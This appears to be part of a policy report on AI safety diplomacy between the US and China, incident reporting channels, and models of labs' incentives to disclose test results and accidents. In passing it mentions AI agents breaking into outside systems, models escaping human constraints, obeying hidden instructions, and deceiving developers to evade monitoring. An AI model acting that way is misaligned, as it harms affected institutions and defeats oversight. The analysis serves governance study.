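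Other writers go further than Amodei in each direction. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog *Noahpinion*, favours extending the American lead to buy time to manage risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the most dangerous research under a treaty led by the United States and China, and accepts that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead". Both positions are more consistent than Amodei's, but the first does little to slow anyone down, and the second would require Washington to give up its lead, which no current leader has offered to do.

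Critics of the lead also worry about what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about one of Amodei's earlier pieces, objects that he never discusses it. Bauschard's example is that Beijing might act against Taiwan or the American AI industry if it believed American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody can test that in advance, but it makes the size of the lead important, since a lead of some months is less alarming than the overwhelming advantage that would make a pause easiest.

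The two aims are therefore compatible for modest agreements. A ban on AI-made bioweapons or a system of accident alerts would not freeze either country's position, and both would benefit even if one were far ahead. The aims conflict more as the agreements become more ambitious, because a speed limit would hold China in second place while the chip controls kept it from catching up. Amodei also thinks the more ambitious agreements are less likely, although he blames the difficulty mainly on verification.

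### From the first dialogue to an incident hotline

Despite the conditions that Yuyuantantian had announced, the two governments held their first AI dialogue under the May agreement, and the American side proposed that they alert each other to AI incidents. Washington had not by then proved that its labs faced the same audit rules, so Beijing either dropped that condition or decided that the meeting was not "substantive". The condition seems to have been mostly a way to state a grievance before the talks.

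Other governments also worried about how safety claims were being used. At a UN Security Council session, Pakistan warned against safety becoming a pretext. It could point to Lutnick's June order on Fable as a recent example. Pakistan also has long experience of technology controls, since Washington has blacklisted many Pakistani firms over the country's nuclear and missile programmes. The warning deserves a hearing, but some of those controls answered a real danger, because a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

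At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the White House presented in a fact sheet on the state visit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei applauded the channel and the steps towards further cooperation. Asia-Pacific leaders had met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but the progress he credited dated from the September summit. He also repeated that the United States should cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

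A hotline does not oblige either government to call. The Early Notification Convention at least specifies what a government must report and to whom. As far as the two governments have made public, the AI channel has no agreed definition of an incident, no threshold or deadline for reporting one, and no neutral body to receive the reports. The American accidents of 2026 show why those gaps matter. They involved Hugging Face, an American company, and Australia's Medicare, so a rule limited to accidents that reach the other country would not have required Washington to tell Beijing about either of them.

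Governments also need to know about an accident before they can report it, and in 2026 they learned of several only months afterwards. Under California's reporting law, incident reports go to a state office, which has no part in a channel between Washington and Beijing. China may learn of accidents sooner, because since November 2025 its rules have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. But those rules cover damage to networks, so a lab whose model misbehaved without damaging anything might not have to report it.

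The channel would be most valuable if an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry, or the reverse, because the accident could look like espionage. Washington and Moscow dealt with a similar fear in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, the caller would have to hand over logs showing what the agents had been told to do, and those logs would reveal much about the model. An AI channel would therefore need a promise of confidentiality like the one in the 1986 convention, and the company would have to trust a rival government to keep it.

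Past crises give reason to doubt that anyone will answer the line. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A line that works only when relations are good would still be useful for ordinary accidents, which are the most likely kind, but it might fail in a crisis, when both sides would need it most.

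### Concern and advantage in Beijing

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

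The main readers of *Qiushi* are party officials, and warning them that AI may threaten human survival is an odd way to gain an advantage over Washington. A Chinese government framework on AI safety also listed loss of human control among the risks in 2024, when there were no talks to influence. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, though a security chief has his own reasons to want one. The national testing standard already burdens Chinese developers, even if it puts political risks first.

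The *Qiushi* essay and the first half of Amodei's essay both make what securitization theory calls a macrosecuritizing claim, in which the thing under threat is humanity as a whole. They describe the danger in very similar terms, and both essays then use it to support a national programme. Amodei argues for preserving the American lead, while Beijing argues for giving China a larger role in writing the rules.

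The clearest sign of that second purpose is the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, and it has become a forum of 29 countries. Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among Global South countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. The organisation gives Beijing an audience that the United States has partly ceded. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI.

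China's rival forum shows that Beijing wants to discuss AI where it sets the agenda, but a country can want that and still fear the technology. The American-backed network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, left China out, and few people concluded that its members cared nothing for safety. Gorbachev called for a treaty on nuclear accidents and, in the same speech, used Chernobyl to argue against American weapons tests.

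Actions that require Beijing to give something up would be better evidence than either the essay or the organisation. Open-weight models are the hardest case because they help Chinese companies win customers abroad and nobody can withdraw them after release. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights despite the model's weak safeguards. If Beijing began to hold back such models, it would give up a commercial and diplomatic advantage for safety. It could also let its labs publish their findings about dangerous abilities, which would go some way towards the equal disclosure that Yuyuantantian demanded of the Americans.

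## What the cases show about labs' incentives to disclose and cooperate

Amodei's plan to slow AI development needs outside evaluators working inside every leading lab, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs companies to tell their governments about accidents. Both depend on developers revealing information that a rival government, or their own, could use against them.

### The cases side by side

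The table applies the four questions to fourteen episodes.

| Episode | How far was the claim true? | Who recast it, and for whom? | What measure followed? | What did the accused or disclosing party do next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS and Fort Detrick | False | KGB, for newspapers in poorer countries | Washington refused joint AIDS research | Showed Soviet visitors round Fort Detrick |
| Covid-19, Wuhan and Fort Detrick | Safety lapses true; no proof of a leak from either | Each government, for its own public and the WHO | American funding bans; Chinese refusal of a second inquiry | China kept data back, as it had from the start |
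| Laboratories in Ukraine | American funding true; weapons claim unsupported | Moscow, for Russians and the UN | Part of the public case for war | Washington and Kyiv answered questions |
| Chernobyl | Concealment true; some death tolls false | Western leaders and Gorbachev, for their own publics | Food ban, caesium limit, reporting treaty | Moscow told foreign experts more than its own people |
| Taishan | Fuel fault true; emergency overstated | Framatome, for American licensing officials | None | China reported to the IAEA |
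| Fukushima water | Water radioactive, but within safety standards | Beijing, for Chinese consumers and Tokyo | Seafood ban, partly lifted, then restored | Japan went on publishing |
| Huawei's test centre | Defects true; no evidence of spying | American officials and British MPs, for ministers | Helped to justify removal from 5G | Huawei kept the centre open |
| Tests of Chinese models | Weak safeguards in several models, not all | Lutnick and members of Congress, for American buyers | Proposed device ban, House inquiry | DeepSeek had already published its weakness |
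| Distillation | Copying likely; loss of safeguards unproven | American labs, then the White House | Official advisory; support for computing limits | Anthropic restricted a feature |
| Claude Code | Monitoring true; "backdoor" overstated | China's industry ministry, for developers | Warning to uninstall or upgrade | Anthropic denied spying |
| Fable and Mythos | Jailbreak true; special danger doubtful | Lutnick, in a secret letter | Eighteen days of export controls | Anthropic gave officials earlier access |
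| Testing accidents | True, mostly by the companies' own account | Albanese and Bonta, for their own voters | Australian investigation, California lawsuit | Both companies published more |
| Pentagon designation | Sabotage fear unsupported | Hegseth and Michael, for contractors | Supply-chain label | Anthropic sued and kept its limits |
| Amodei's essay | Accident true; forecast untested | Chinese state media, for readers at home and abroad | None | Amodei repeated his case |

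Only the AIDS story was fundamentally false. Most of the others used a true finding to support a larger claim than it justified, as when an accurate report of staff shortages in Wuhan was cited as proof of a leak. The strength of a government's response did not depend much on the quality of the evidence. Russia used an unsupported story to help justify a war, while China took no measures over the well-documented accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

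Unlike most of the older targets, the American AI companies have so far faced penalties for disclosure mainly from their own authorities, through Lutnick's order, Hegseth's label and Bonta's lawsuit. Officials invoked China in the disputes over the order and the label.

Most parties that had disclosed something continued to disclose. China's handling of the Covid data is the clearest exception. But a table like this is bound to look encouraging, because a company that kept a bad result secret would not appear in it.

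### Whether to publish a test result

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model of a firm deciding whether to tell investors something it knows about itself. Smith teaches a simplified version at Stanford in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and that version also fits a lab deciding whether to disclose a safety test result.

Suppose each lab has one safety result, and the results are spread evenly between 0 (very unsafe) and 1 (very safe). A lab can publish its result truthfully or say nothing. Outsiders rate a lab that publishes at its actual result and a silent lab at the average result of all silent labs. Each lab tries to maximize its rating, minus a cost *c* if it publishes.

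If publishing costs nothing, almost every lab should eventually publish. Suppose labs' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only labs above 0.9 publish at first. The silent labs then average 0.45, so if outsiders assume each silent lab is average for that group, any lab between 0.45 and 0.9 would do better by publishing. Once those labs publish, the silent average drops to 0.225, and more labs have a reason to publish. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling, and if it happened in practice, nobody would need a law to make labs publish.

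If publishing has a cost *c*, some labs stay silent. Labs publish results above some threshold *T*, and the silent labs' results average *T*/2. A lab at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

| Cost of publishing | Threshold | Share of labs that publish | Rating of a silent lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | – |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
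| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |

If staff time and ordinary trade secrets cost a lab 0.1, and the disclosure penalty adds 0.2, the share of labs that publish falls from 80% to 40%. Labs with results between 0.2 and 0.6 stop publishing, so the public no longer sees results from many middling labs, as well as the worst ones. Silence also becomes less embarrassing, because the better labs that join the silent group raise its average rating from 0.1 to 0.3. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes the same relationship in Verrecchia's paper, where a higher fixed cost raises the threshold for disclosing.

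In this model, the labs' average rating is 0.5 whatever they do, so as a group they lose the money they spend on disclosure. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Customers and governments gain from disclosure because they learn which labs are safer, so there is a good reason for somebody outside the industry to set the rule.

### Where the model fits AI badly

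The model assumes that outsiders always draw the right conclusion when a lab publishes nothing, but real customers may not notice. If they assumed every silent lab had the industry average result of 0.5, a lab would publish only when its result minus the cost of publishing exceeded 0.5. At a cost of 0.1, 40% of labs would publish instead of 80%, and at a cost of 0.3, 20% would. Report cards that mark companies down for publishing nothing, such as the Future of Life Institute's, are useful because customers might otherwise miss the omission.

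Outsiders also need to know that a result exists. Ronald Dye's 1985 variant of the model, which Smith also covers, assumes that some firms have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose half of all labs never ran the test. Even if publishing is free, a lab that did run it will publish only a result above about 0.41, because a lab with a worse result can pass for one that never tested. Chinese developers are in a similar position abroad, because foreign customers cannot tell whether a developer that published no hacking result got a bad one or never ran the test.

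The cost of publishing also depends on the result. Smith calls this a common criticism of the original model, and it matters here because a rival will quote a bad safety result and ignore a good one. Suppose publishing costs the worst possible lab 0.2 and the best nothing, with the cost falling evenly in between. The average cost is 0.1, the same as the flat cost in the second row of the table, but the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.29 and the share of labs that publishes falls from 80% to 71%, so more bad results stay hidden.

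Publishing a strong result on a test of a model's abilities can be risky for a lab. Investors like to hear that a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, but the same news may frighten a government into restricting it. In 1990, Alfred Wagenhofer studied a firm facing this kind of trade-off and found that it may disclose only moderate values. A lab might likewise publish its middling scores and withhold both the embarrassing and the alarming ones.

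The model also assumes that whatever a lab publishes is true, but Anthropic's July account of its accidents needed correcting in September. DeepSeek published no false numbers, but its choice of benchmarks made V4 Pro look better than it was.

Finally, labs sometimes have good reason to withhold details, because publishing the exact steps of a successful attack helps the next attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off: openness makes a company accountable, but secrecy protects against people who would misuse what they learn. If labs publish fewer results, they could therefore be more cautious about dangerous details, more afraid of critics, or both.

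### Whether to report an accident

A lab's choice is simpler after an accident. Let *D* be what the lab loses by reporting the accident, *H* what it loses if it hides the accident and outsiders find out, and *p* the chance that they find out. A lab that hides the accident loses *pH* on average, so it does better to report when *pH* is larger than *D*, that is, when *p* is larger than *D*/*H*.

Suppose a lab loses *D* = 4 if it reports a problem and *H* = 10 if it hides the problem and is discovered. It reports if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 4/10, or 0.4. If a rival government will exploit any report, and this adds 3 to *D*, the threshold rises to 0.7. The rival would presumably also exploit a cover-up. If that adds 3 to *H* as well, the threshold is 7/13, or about 0.54, which is still higher than 0.4. Adding the same amount to both losses always raises the threshold when *H*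 is larger than *D*, because *D* grows by a larger proportion. Rivalry would have to add 7.5 to *H* to keep the threshold at 0.4 after adding 3 to *D*.

That could happen if the accident hit the rival. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese ministry and the lab said nothing, the break-in would look like espionage once discovered. If that added 20 to *H* while a prompt report still brought an extra loss of 3, the threshold would drop to 7/30, or about 0.23. Rivalry therefore discourages labs most from reporting accidents at home, which a rival would learn about only from the report. It may encourage them to report accidents that cross the border.

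The accidents of 2026 suggest that fear of discovery is only part of the explanation. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. If Anthropic thought its chance of exposure was one in ten, reporting made sense only if *D* was less than a tenth of *H*. Either the company expected reporting to do it very little harm, perhaps because it would look better than OpenAI, or it cared about something the calculation leaves out, such as the views of its own staff.

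Staff also affect *p*. A few executives can't easily keep an accident secret when it shows up in shared logs, and the allegation that OpenAI managers pressed employees to keep quiet about the wiki incident became news anyway. The model leaves out delay, which was the main complaint of Australia and the Philadelphia police. A lab may intend to report and still wait three months while lawyers and engineers argue over the details.

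Prosecutors can change both *D* and *H*. Bonta's use of OpenAI's own reports against it raises *D* for every Californian lab, and his accusation that it hid other incidents raises *H*. If he or a court treated the incidents OpenAI reported more leniently than any it hid, the increase in *D* would be smaller, but the increase in *H* would remain.

### What happened to scientists with Chinese colleagues

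The best data on how political suspicion affects research come from American medical research. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and investigations of individual scientists followed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It measured how the gap between the two groups changed after 2018, allowing for each scientist's earlier record.

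The scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1% fewer papers in medicine and the life sciences than they otherwise would have, and citations to their papers fell by 10.1%. The drop began in 2019, before the pandemic. It was larger for scientists of Asian heritage and in fields that had relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners. New partners in other countries did not make up the loss. Part of the fall in citations may reflect Chinese colleagues citing the work less often.

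By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved only 214 scientists, so nearly all of the 35,140 lost output without being investigated. Most of those investigated had allegedly failed to declare foreign resources. A scientist who had declared everything had no legal reason to stop working with China, but several of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed said they were now less willing to start projects with Chinese partners.

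The study measures collaboration and output, so it can't directly show whether anyone hid results. It does support one part of the argument about AI labs: a few visible cases can change the behaviour of many people who have not been accused. A lab's lawyers could advise against a joint project with a Chinese institute after seeing only a few companies lose contracts. Cooperation with allies can suffer too, as it did when Lutnick's order shut out Britain's testers.

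### Why governments keep evidence to themselves

States face a similar problem when they know that another state has broken a rule. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call it the disclosure dilemma. A government or firm would benefit from releasing information that incriminates someone else or clears its own name, but others could then adapt in ways that hurt it. A target can learn what to hide from a spy satellite's photographs, and competitors can use a firm's cost figures.

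The dilemma can lead an accused party to give up part of its defence. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada had a great deal of information that could have helped to clear it but held much of it back, Carnegie and Carson write in a draft of the book. Removing the sensitive parts often fails as well, because what remains is unconvincing. Anthropic had this problem when it blamed Chinese spies for an attack and published too little technical detail for outsiders to check its claim.

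One solution is an international body that receives sensitive material, checks it, keeps it secret, and publishes only its conclusions. Almost half of the international organisations in a dataset of 106 have some procedure of this kind (the total is from Ethics & International Affairs, 2021). Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the IAEA and found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

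That is encouraging for a confidential AI incident channel, but the IAEA's informants were reporting on other countries. A lab that reports its own accident doesn't get the benefit of incriminating a rival, so secrecy alone would probably draw out less information. Governments can also choose what they tell a confidential body. Washington, for example, could send a neutral AI body its evidence about MiniMax and nothing about OpenAI.

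Publicity can even weaken a rule. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that news of violations can make breaking the rule seem normal, and can alarm other states into breaking it themselves. American officials sometimes hid what they knew about other countries' nuclear programmes when they thought the progress could not be reversed. OpenAI's defence against California, that every major lab has the same problem, is an example of making violations seem normal. But governments cannot write sensible rules about accidents they have never heard of, and there are still few AI rules for publicity to undermine.

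### Why accusations from rivals backfire

The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in Public Seminar that governments often shame their rivals because they have little to lose and can damage an opponent. The accused government has no friendship to protect, can dismiss the criticism as cynical, and may win support at home by defying it. Her example is Uganda's 2009 anti-homosexuality bill, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and suspended aid, and many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of national independence. Criticism from friends is rarer but more persuasive. In the UN's regular reviews of human rights, states criticize their partners less harshly but are more likely to accept a partner's recommendation than the same advice from another state.

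OpenAI apologised to Australia within a week of Albanese's announcement, whereas Anthropic denied China's charge about Claude Code. The contrast fits Terman's pattern, but the accusations also differed in accuracy. The Australian breach had plainly happened, and China's term "backdoor" was an exaggeration.

Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, tested the effect on the public with an online survey of 1,200 people in China. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in the country, a second read the same criticism from the African Union, and a third read nothing. The American criticism made people less critical of their own country. The share with grievances about women's rights fell by about 6.6 percentage points, and willingness to sign a petition for improvements fell by 7.7. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

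When the survey later told respondents that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people, the effect of the American criticism disappeared. This result is less reliable than the first because the same people were answering the question a second time. The survey also measured immediate reactions to a subject far from AI, and its respondents were internet users who were richer and better educated than average.

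Still, it offers American officials a plausible warning. Lutnick condemned a whole country's products with the phrase "adversary AI", and *People's Daily* has long reported American criticism more readily than anyone else's. A Chinese user who reads such criticism may become less inclined to demand better safeguards from DeepSeek. That user can check CAISI's finding that one named model obeys a particular kind of hidden instruction, and has less reason to feel insulted by it.

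### What labs publish now

The broadest measure of openness is an annual score from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, and they disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. Five companies named the outside evaluators of their models' risks, and three published how well their safeguards work.

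The fall is hard to interpret and may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers changed the criteria in 2025 and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, while the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that does not take part may lose points for things it would have disclosed if asked. Meta, which was already in the index, saw its score fall from 60 to 31.

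If the disclosure penalty were the main cause, labs in the same country should have become similarly secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes instead that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored how firmly each company commits itself to sharing test results, points to the same conclusion.

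| Company | Score | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | Summaries for the public, staff, government and its board |
| OpenAI | 64% | Publishes the factors behind major releases |
| Microsoft | 64% | Publishes models' capabilities and limitations |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | "Aims" to tell governments about serious risks; no promise to publish results |

All four companies answer to Washington and face the same Chinese rivals. Anthropic, the company Beijing criticises most, also promises the most. But the scores measure only promises. Both studies also date from December 2025, before the distillation advisory, the Fable order and the testing accidents, so they cannot show how those events changed anyone's behaviour.

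None of the AI episodes includes a statement or internal document in which a lab says it withheld a test result because a rival government might use it. Some come fairly close. Anthropic limited the editing of earlier messages to prevent copying, and those limits also restrict what outside researchers can do. The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, but CAISI is a government body, not a lab. OpenAI allegedly kept incidents back, but fear of lawsuits or embarrassment would explain that at least as well as fear of China.

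This is weak evidence that no lab has withheld a result, since doing so leaves little trace. California's lawsuit may produce better evidence, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over the messages in which its staff decided what to publish.

### Reporting duties

California's 2025 law, SB 53, affects both decisions. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. In the first theoretical model, this removes the choice of whether to disclose. A lab with a poor result must publish too, so it can no longer stay silent and be mistaken for a better lab. Every lab now bears the cost *c*. The law lets companies leave out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and they still choose most of the tests, so they keep some choice over what to disclose.

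Its rules on accidents change all three terms of the second model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A fine of up to a million dollars raises *H*. Protection for whistleblowers raises *p*. The state does not have to release the incident reports under its public records law, which lowers *D*.

Judging by the numbers, the last of these deserves more attention. When rivalry has raised *D* to 7 and *H* to 13, the threshold is about 0.54. To bring it back to 0.4, a government could add 4.5 to *H*, which is more than the entire burden of reporting without rivalry, or take 1.8 off *D*, which is a little over half of what rivalry added. A million dollars is far too little to raise *H* that much for a company of OpenAI's size. Confidential handling might well lower *D* enough, although California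 doesn't promise leniency to a company that reports promptly, and the state that receives the reports can also sue.

The law's definition of loss of control is a bigger weakness. It covers only cases that cause death or injury, or in which the model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it.

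The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in some respects. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have five days to report cyber-attacks and thefts of model parameters. European law requires officials to keep business secrets confidential, so reporting under the code also lowers *D* compared with a public announcement.

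OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese company. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act it helps companies follow applies equally to American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU. Yuyuantantian's demand for equal rules is easiest to meet in a third party's market, because neither the US nor China has to accept the other's inspectors.

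### Peer review, joint tests and neutral evaluators

Confidential peer review, as nuclear operators practise it through WANO, lowers *D* much more, because only peers learn of the fault. It doesn't change the decision whether to publish, since customers see nothing new. Microsoft already seems to share details of its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI companies. Extending the arrangement to China would be harder, because the labs compete for customers, which power stations in different countries rarely do, and American labs accuse Chinese ones of theft.

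Joint testing by two governments mainly improves the test. Richarson also reports Verrecchia's 1990 result that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it looks worse. To illustrate with the first model, suppose a crude test can move outsiders' rating of a lab only between 0.25 and 0.75. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, labs rated above 0.45 publish, which is 60% of them, compared with 80% for a precise test. A method that American and Chinese testers had both checked would also be harder for either government to dismiss.

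Such work can expose secrets, however. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies, including Jeffrey Ding's history of American help with Soviet, Russian and Chinese nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked revealing sensitive information. Testers could avoid much of this risk by starting with models that anyone can download, so that neither side would need access to the other's unreleased models. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could run the same hijacking test on GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss and compare the results, as the laboratories that measured the Fukushima seawater did. The remaining obstacle, which Jia and colleagues measured, is that American testers may fear that working with Chinese colleagues would damage their careers.

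A neutral evaluator can reduce *c* by making it harder for critics to claim that a lab chose flattering tests. METR played a similar role for OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR is also American, so a Chinese official would have little reason to consider it neutral. The survey in China suggests that even a body both sides accept may not persuade people, since criticism from the African Union didn't change their views, though it caused no backlash.

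The IAEA had a similar experience at Fukushima, where Beijing banned the fish despite the agency's findings. A neutral evaluator makes publishing less risky for labs when the audience would change its mind if it saw good data, as a hospital in Brazil choosing between an American and a Chinese model might. It would not have helped Anthropic in June, when Lutnick imposed his order on a model that the government had already helped to test.
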